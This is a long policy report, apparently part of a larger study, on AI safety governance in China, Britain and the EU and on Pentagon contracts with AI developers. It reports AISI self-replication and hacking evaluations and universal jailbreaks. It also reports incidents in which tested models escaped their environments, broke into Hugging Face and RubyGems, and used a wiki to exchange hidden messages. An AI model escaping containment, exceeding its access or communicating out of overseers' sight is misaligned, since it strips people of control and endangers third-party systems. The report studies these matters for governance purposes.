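On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi Jinping then told members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He also wanted China to overcome its dependence on others for advanced chips and basic software.

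No statement on AI policy in China carries more authority than one Xi makes to the Politburo. Officials have since repeated his formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response in AI Plus and in several Party articles, so it has clearly reached lower levels of the hierarchy. But it is still only a statement, and it leaves officials to decide which risks to monitor and what counts as an emergency.

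The **China AI Safety and Development Association** first appeared publicly in February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. Its founders intended it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT. Much of its work is representing China in international discussions.

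The association has no legal right to examine a model before release. Britain's AISI has none either, but it has its own large technical staff and a published record of pre-release tests. Some of the association's members test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of whether Chinese and foreign models could help with hacking and biological weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

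The standards committee TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Preventing loss of control, which the first version had mentioned, became one of the guiding principles. The new version also added advice on keeping humans in charge, including emergency mechanisms for stopping a system in extreme situations. It proposed grading risks by severity and warned that a model could give terrorists the knowledge to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also noted that defects in open-source models can spread to every product built on them, and that criminals can retrain these models for harmful purposes.

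The framework is as detailed as many Western policies on these points, but, like the first version, it is not binding. Chinese standards can gain force when regulators build them into a compulsory procedure, as they did with TC260's question bank for registering chatbots. If regulators added tests for hacking or self-replication to that procedure, the framework would begin to affect companies preparing to release a chatbot.

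China produces many AI standards. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 key ones by August 2026, according to China Securities Journal's *Ministry to Channel Finance Through AI Funds* (2026), and the market regulator says that China has led work on 78 international standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 concern applications such as smart cities and manufacturing, while the other 29 cover general matters, including data governance and security. A separate guideline on generative AI deals with deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. These are real problems, but the number of standards is a poor measure of preparation for loss of control.

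The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article thus covers both industrial support and safety, but it does not require developers to test frontier models or report the results. The amendments also raised fines for network security failures, which may lead AI companies to protect their systems better.

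### Two statements in November 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and create safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. He said that the government would encourage developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and security flaws voluntarily. He also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and said that regulators should reduce the burden of compliance. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (Zhou Yifei, 2026) gives a full account of his remarks.

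Wang presented safety as a shared problem and called for countries to coordinate their warnings about flaws and risks, according to Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Require All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026). He said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them.

Wang's remarks are probably a good guide to what officials are working on, because he speaks for a powerful agency and journalists heard him describe its plans for the next five years. But he is a deputy department head, and his agency cannot pass a law. Caixin's *China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still had no national AI law when he spoke. Earlier in the year the justice minister, He Rong, had promised only to speed up the study of one. Wang's wording goes further, but the accounts of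 his remarks mention no date for a draft.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

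Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese views of AI safety, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him but adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The essay does not bind any ministry, but it is good evidence that Party writers are now allowed to discuss human extinction as a serious possibility, because *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if they thought the leadership would object.

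The rest of the essay is more conventional. The warning is one sentence in a long passage that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control and favours "red lines", but does not specify them. The essay also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably not put first.

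Only weeks earlier, on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and next about cyberthreats to sensitive information. As head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, Chen would have more influence than a *Qiushi* essayist over any secret government use of AI.

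*Qiushi*'s website had discussed loss of control in July, after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?*, concluded that the risk was real and that leading companies should develop AI prudently. But Zhong also ruled out refusing to develop the technology, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-driven approach. The November essay is a little more persuasive because it describes the danger as a property of frontier models in general, and it is easier to call for prudence when the company at fault is American.

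### Where safety would cost something

Most of these safety measures do not hinder the industrial programme. Detecting deepfakes, fixing software flaws and making models more reliable all help companies sell AI. Alignment research, which the industry ministry also promised to support in August 2026, could help too, since customers want systems that follow instructions. The government's priorities are clearer where safety would slow an industry down.

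The missing AI law is one such case. The State Council listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase it used again in AI Plus. There are respectable reasons to wait, since a broad law could soon be out of date, regulators can revise narrower rules quickly, and China already had compulsory registration for public chatbots. But those rules do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, so the delay left open the gap that matters most for loss of control. Wang's statement suggests that the government has become more willing to legislate, but a law might not fill that gap, since he also promised sandboxes and lighter compliance.

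Chinese developers still disclose little about dangerous abilities, as the poor grades from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 suggest. DeepSeek has sometimes disclosed more. When it described its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, it included safety tests and admitted that users could trick the model into producing workable plans for making explosives. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with external risk controls. This was a useful admission because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those controls. No national rule requires DeepSeek to publish such tests for its next model, and when Wang spoke of disclosure in November 2026, he said only that the government would encourage it.

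The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models. The government promotes them through AI Plus and the five-year plan, while TC260 has warned about their misuse. So far the government has favoured promotion. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, lists three powerful models whose developers published the weights in 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, and beat Anthropic's Mythos 5. One test can mislead, and Barry's broader comparison put open-weight models six to seven months behind on hacking skills. Even so, a careful government might want to examine this ability before anyone could download the model, and there is no public sign that Chinese regulators did so.

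Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a serious argument for open release in September 2026: without it, a few companies might keep the best AI for a small elite. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that frontier intelligence should be available to everyone "in an open and cheap way". Liu also admitted that he felt trapped in a "cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on if he slowed down. Supporters of open release can add that an open model several months behind the frontier gives attackers little they could not get from a better closed one.

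That last point is weaker than it looks. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block suspicious accounts and fix safeguards that fail. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and a user with modest skills can retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests. The argument also depends on China being behind. If a Chinese developer held the lead and kept publishing its weights, it would give every other country and every criminal group the most capable AI. A government that wanted to use its lead to gain time for safety would first have to stop or restrict the publication of weights.

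Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed or refused the release of a frontier model because of dangerous abilities or loss of control. Such cases may have occurred in private, since regulators publish which systems they approve but not which they reject, and a company might prefer to describe a safety delay as a technical one. But the government has had good reason to publicise an example, because it often tells other countries that it takes AI safety seriously.

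Officials have also not publicly objected to the most ambitious plans of Chinese companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". An intelligence explosion would begin with this kind of self-improvement. Neither the *Qiushi* essay nor Wang called for a slowdown.

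The government has been willing to slow its developers down for other reasons. They have had to wait for chatbot approvals, and its limits on Nvidia chips left some of them with less computing power than they could have bought. It accepted the commercial loss from the chip limits for the sake of industrial independence, while Chinese companies were still trying to catch up with American ones.

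## Britain and the European Union, 2025 to 2026: testing without a law, and a law in force

Britain and the European Union were trying to influence models that companies mostly built elsewhere. Britain still relied on its testing institute, which had no legal powers. The EU had passed a law and, from August 2026, could fine developers that broke it.

### A new name for the AISI

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and was to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess frontier models.

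The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". eWeek called this a significant departure, because the institute's original task had included social harms. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Kyle raised loss of control in his letter, though the press release did not mention it. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. In July 2025 the AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund with contributions from companies and charities. By contrast, when the American institute changed its name that June, its new list of tasks did not mention the evasion of human oversight.

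The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, interpreted the British change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. The partnership with the defence laboratory gives this some support, although Kyle described the laboratory's role as assessing what the models could do. The government insisted that the British institute's work would not change, and the tests it has published mostly support that claim.

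### What the testers found

In April 2025 the AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests to measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. RepliBench divides the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. The AISI gave five models 65 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

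In tests by Britain's AISI, the models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. These tests addressed loss of control, which had no separate section in the institute's 2024 joint work with the US AISI.

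The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models over two years. Their average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, for every system they examined. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and over seven hours on another released six months later. Developers could make safeguards much harder to break, but a skilled team could still defeat them within a day.

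In April 2026 the AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking skills. It solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do a year earlier. The AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

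Long attacks are difficult because a mistake at any point can end them. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 32 would be

0.9<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.03.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result was still clear evidence of a risk to weakly defended companies.

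The AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and, by October 2026, more than a hundred technical experts, but it still depended on developers' goodwill. The British government signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements combined safety research with plans to use the companies' AI in public services and the wider economy. The government was therefore examining these companies' products while also seeking them as partners in economic growth.

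Personal ties added to the problem. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to ministers, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford did not run the AISI, so the case does not cast doubt on its test results.

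The US government may also have some influence over what the AISI can test. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

### The missing British law

The Labour government had promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would delay the legislation by at least a year. The next month, in reply to a parliamentary question about whether the AISI would receive statutory powers, the government said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark, 2025).

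This approach suits many products. A medical regulator, for example, can judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator could. But it does little about a model that escapes from its developer's test servers, because the model does not yet have customers or belong to a regulated industry.

Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In a parliamentary debate in June, a speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on the government's "chronically insufficient" approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October,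 *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

A few days later, ministers announced more specific plans. The Cabinet Office said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. They would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. These measures could limit the damage from a system that got out of control, but they are not the promised law on developers. Kanishka Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them.

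In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the same day, Narayan compared the AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without its owner's consent, a power the AISI lacks.

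The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praised the AISI but listed ten gaps around it, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports, no adequate controls on training and internal use, and no power to halt deployment. The committee recommended legislation and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. It acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction make most of the advanced models. That makes enforcement harder, but it does not explain why ministers had not required incident reports from developers that operate in Britain or sell to British customers.

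### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that officials originally meant to regulate only applications of AI, such as software for sorting job candidates. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

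Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it.

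The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, so a cluster that needed about 29 days to reach Biden's would reach the EU's in just under three. The EU's rules therefore cover many more models, and they require more than disclosure. A developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
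- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. But the Act does not require permission before release, so a developer is still the first to judge whether its own model is safe enough.

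### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the law. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework, reporting on each model's risks and, in many cases, getting an outside evaluation.

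The code of practice also defines "without undue delay" more precisely. A signatory should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

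OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Refusing has less effect than it did with the White House commitments, because the Act binds any company that offers a covered model in the EU. A company that has not signed must show compliance another way.

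### Delays and softening

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by more than a year. CFG (2026), a European think tank, observed that the EU was reshaping the Act before enforcement had fully begun.

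The postponement affected a different part of the Act, so it is not good evidence of a retreat on frontier safety. Enforcement of the rules for frontier models began on schedule, despite industry complaints and a US administration hostile to EU regulation of American companies.

Until then, the EU, like Britain, could access models only with developers' consent. A Commission official said in a news report carried by KFGO that OpenAI had offered access, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The AISI, which developers already trusted, had achieved more by April, when it published its own test of Mythos Preview and the EU could not yet enforce its law.

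### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. The maximum fine for a developer with annual worldwide turnover *T* is

max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Next Web quotes the lawyer Elisabetta Righini, who points out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

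The Commission used these powers within weeks. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it sent requests to more than 30 developers, asking how they secured their models, allowed outside testing and monitored models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said such requests are a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

Incident reporting started poorly. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. But the Commission's spokesman would not say when OpenAI filed that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident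 report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The wiki case also revealed a weakness in the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code's deadlines concern security breaches and serious harm, and that the episode fits neither category neatly. Agents coordinating without permission could be an early sign of loss of control even if they damage nothing, so a system that requires reports only after damage will miss some of the most useful warnings.

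The Commission's main inquiries concern the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies tested their models in environments the models could not escape. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. In early December the Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies.

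### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The investigations may depend on the Act's research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the escapes happened during internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation". Its duties are easiest to apply to something a company sells, and an order to withdraw a model from the market has little effect if the company never placed it on the market.

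The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

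If a developer's model escaped during a test in May and the company released it in August, the Commission's reading would require the company to have managed the risk of escape from the start of training. Under the narrow reading, the company would owe regulators nothing in May, but would have to take the escape into account when assessing the model for release. If it never released the model, the regulator would have no role under the narrow reading.

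The companies have a reasonable case on the Act's wording. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, and the models escaped into real companies' systems by accident. The Commission has the better argument about purpose, because loss of control may well happen before release, and a duty to prevent it is of little use if it begins only afterwards. If the courts side with the companies, the EU would have to amend the Act to close the gap.

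Even a successful investigation might have limited effect. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify precautions, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

### Expertise in London, power in Brussels

| | Britain | European Union |
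|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developer's consent | Legal power to evaluate |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Compulsory for serious incidents |
| Power to halt a model | None | Can restrict or recall a model on the market |
| Models in internal testing | Developer's consent | Disputed |
| Technical expertise | Over 100 experts at the AISI | Still recruiting, with 60 outside advisers |

The AI Office is trying to catch up. It has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and it plans to hire specialist companies for some of its testing. But the panel did not meet in person until 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Bertuzzi notes that the EU has limited resources and must compete with private companies for staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's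 negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needed more political backing, money and technical skill.

Britain could probably give the AISI a legal right to test models more easily than the EU could build a comparable team. The first would take a short bill, and the second would take years. The AISI might lose some of the developers' goodwill if it gained that right. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. But developers have continued to deal with the EU's AI Office since it gained the power to fine them, which suggests that legal powers need not end cooperation.

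### If the leading developer were their own

The EU has faced a mild version of this situation. In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and instead proposed codes of conduct without immediate penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American ones. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Neither company was close to leading the world, but the EU's three largest economies were already willing to weaken the rules for them.

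The final Act kept binding duties for the largest models, despite opposition from national governments that wanted to protect a local company. EU institutions can therefore resist such pressure, but doing so would be much harder if the company led the world and Europe's economy and defence depended on it. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it would not restrain a government that built a frontier system for its armed forces.

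Enforcing the Act against American companies puts the EU's trade and access to technology at risk. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under another law in July 2026, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach European customers a few weeks late as companies complete their paperwork. Given these risks, a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come fairly close to a sacrifice by the EU, which had not imposed one by early December.

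It is harder to predict from Britain's record how its government would treat a leading developer based there. The government could no longer argue that the important companies were out of reach, and the AISI already has the staff to examine the developer's models. But ministers have delayed a law for more than two years, even though it would mainly affect foreign companies. They would have more to lose by restraining a British company that brought in tax revenue and employed voters.

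## Defence contracts with AI developers, 2023 to January 2026

The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and Biden's 2023 executive order left them to a separate memorandum. In the United States, the president and the Pentagon write the rules for military AI, and the Pentagon also buys it. In 2024 the Pentagon's work with language models was still mostly small trials. By January 2026 its leaders wanted every new frontier model in service within 30 days of public release.

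### Rules for the government's own use

The oldest of these rules, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon updated it in January 2023 but kept its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires testing and review by senior officials but does not ban autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through this process, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever stopped one.

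The definition fits language models poorly. If a model drafts a list of targets and an officer spends only a few seconds approving each one, a human has still intervened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes wider disagreement about what the term covers.

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of 24 October 2024, Biden told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, warning that the country could otherwise lose ground to its competitors. He also told the US AISI to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, and other agencies to develop classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks. Each agency, rather than the US AISI, would judge the models it meant to use for national security.

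The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied the memorandum, listed nine forbidden uses. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
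- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Other uses were permitted but classed as "high-impact". These included identifying people in real time for military action and running malicious software that spreads without human oversight. Before using AI in these ways, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and make particular people accountable for its decisions. They could use it only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

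The framework restricted the government itself, so it is better evidence of caution than a rule for companies would be. But the government gave up little, because several of the uses it banned were already illegal, and no president is likely to have wanted another, letting software start a nuclear war. The framework also allowed waivers, left weapons to Directive 3000.09 and gave outsiders no rights they could enforce in court.

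In June 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum and its guidance with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He forbade censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and required testing, but did not repeat the rules on casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that agencies received little guidance on how to protect people's rights. Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force.

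### From bans to contracts

AI developers once had stricter rules than the government. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies designed mainly to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Both commitments were voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them when defence work became more attractive.

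Defence work with AI developers was still modest in 2024. Fortune (2024) calculated that the Pentagon had awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, an average of about $2 million each. A second Fortune (2024) article described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million, which was not guaranteed, was more than all 323 companies had received in those two years. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the companies were to develop AI agents for "key national security missions", which the Pentagon did not name.

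xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently produced a stream of racist and antisemitic comments after an update. A careful buyer would want to know how an update could change a model's behaviour so much. The Pentagon may have chosen xAI before this happened, but it went ahead with the announcement.

### What the contract papers show

The Intercept sued for the contracts under freedom of information law and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting".

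The companies also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise it on its AI strategy and join its staff in crisis simulations. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations, threats and plans. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military needs could influence how the companies developed their models.

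The contracts also required the companies to forecast the risks of their next models, so that the Pentagon could reduce those risks and avoid surprises. This is a point in the Pentagon's favour, since a customer indifferent to danger would have little reason to ask for forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. That is a good reason for independent testers to check the forecasts, but they are still worth requiring because developers know their unreleased models best.

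The table separates what the papers state from what remains unknown.

| Subject | Stated in the released papers | Redacted or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" | Descriptions of products added later |
| Engineers | Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI staff can work in combat commands and other "warfighting support settings" | Their work on particular operations |
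| Oversight | The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight" | The whole text of that section |
| Refusals | One version of OpenAI's contract asks for "minimal refusal rates" | Whether the final contract did |

The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. The government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks, so this does not show that they accepted weaker oversight. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that engineers are helping the military build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The references to warfighting and autonomous systems make this plausible, but none of the contract passages The Intercept quotes describes a targeting system.

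The request about refusals appears in a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI confirms that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, but says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received is labelled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI accepted.

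The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to ask. A bomb-disposal officer, for example, needs answers about explosives that a public chatbot might refuse to give. But an overall refusal rate is a poor target because it counts justified refusals along with mistaken ones. Suppose a model should refuse a share *b* of all requests, and the customer accepts refusals of at most a smaller share *r*. Even if the model never refuses a legitimate request, it must comply with at least

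1 − *r*/*b*

of the requests it should refuse. If 2% of requests are illegal or dangerous and the limit is 1%, at least half of them will get through. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by measuring mistaken refusals separately. The published wording does not include a number or make this distinction.

### The strategy memo of January 2026

In a 9 January memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He set up seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Another, GenAI.mil, would give frontier models to three million military and civilian staff. It had launched the previous month, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’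 for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

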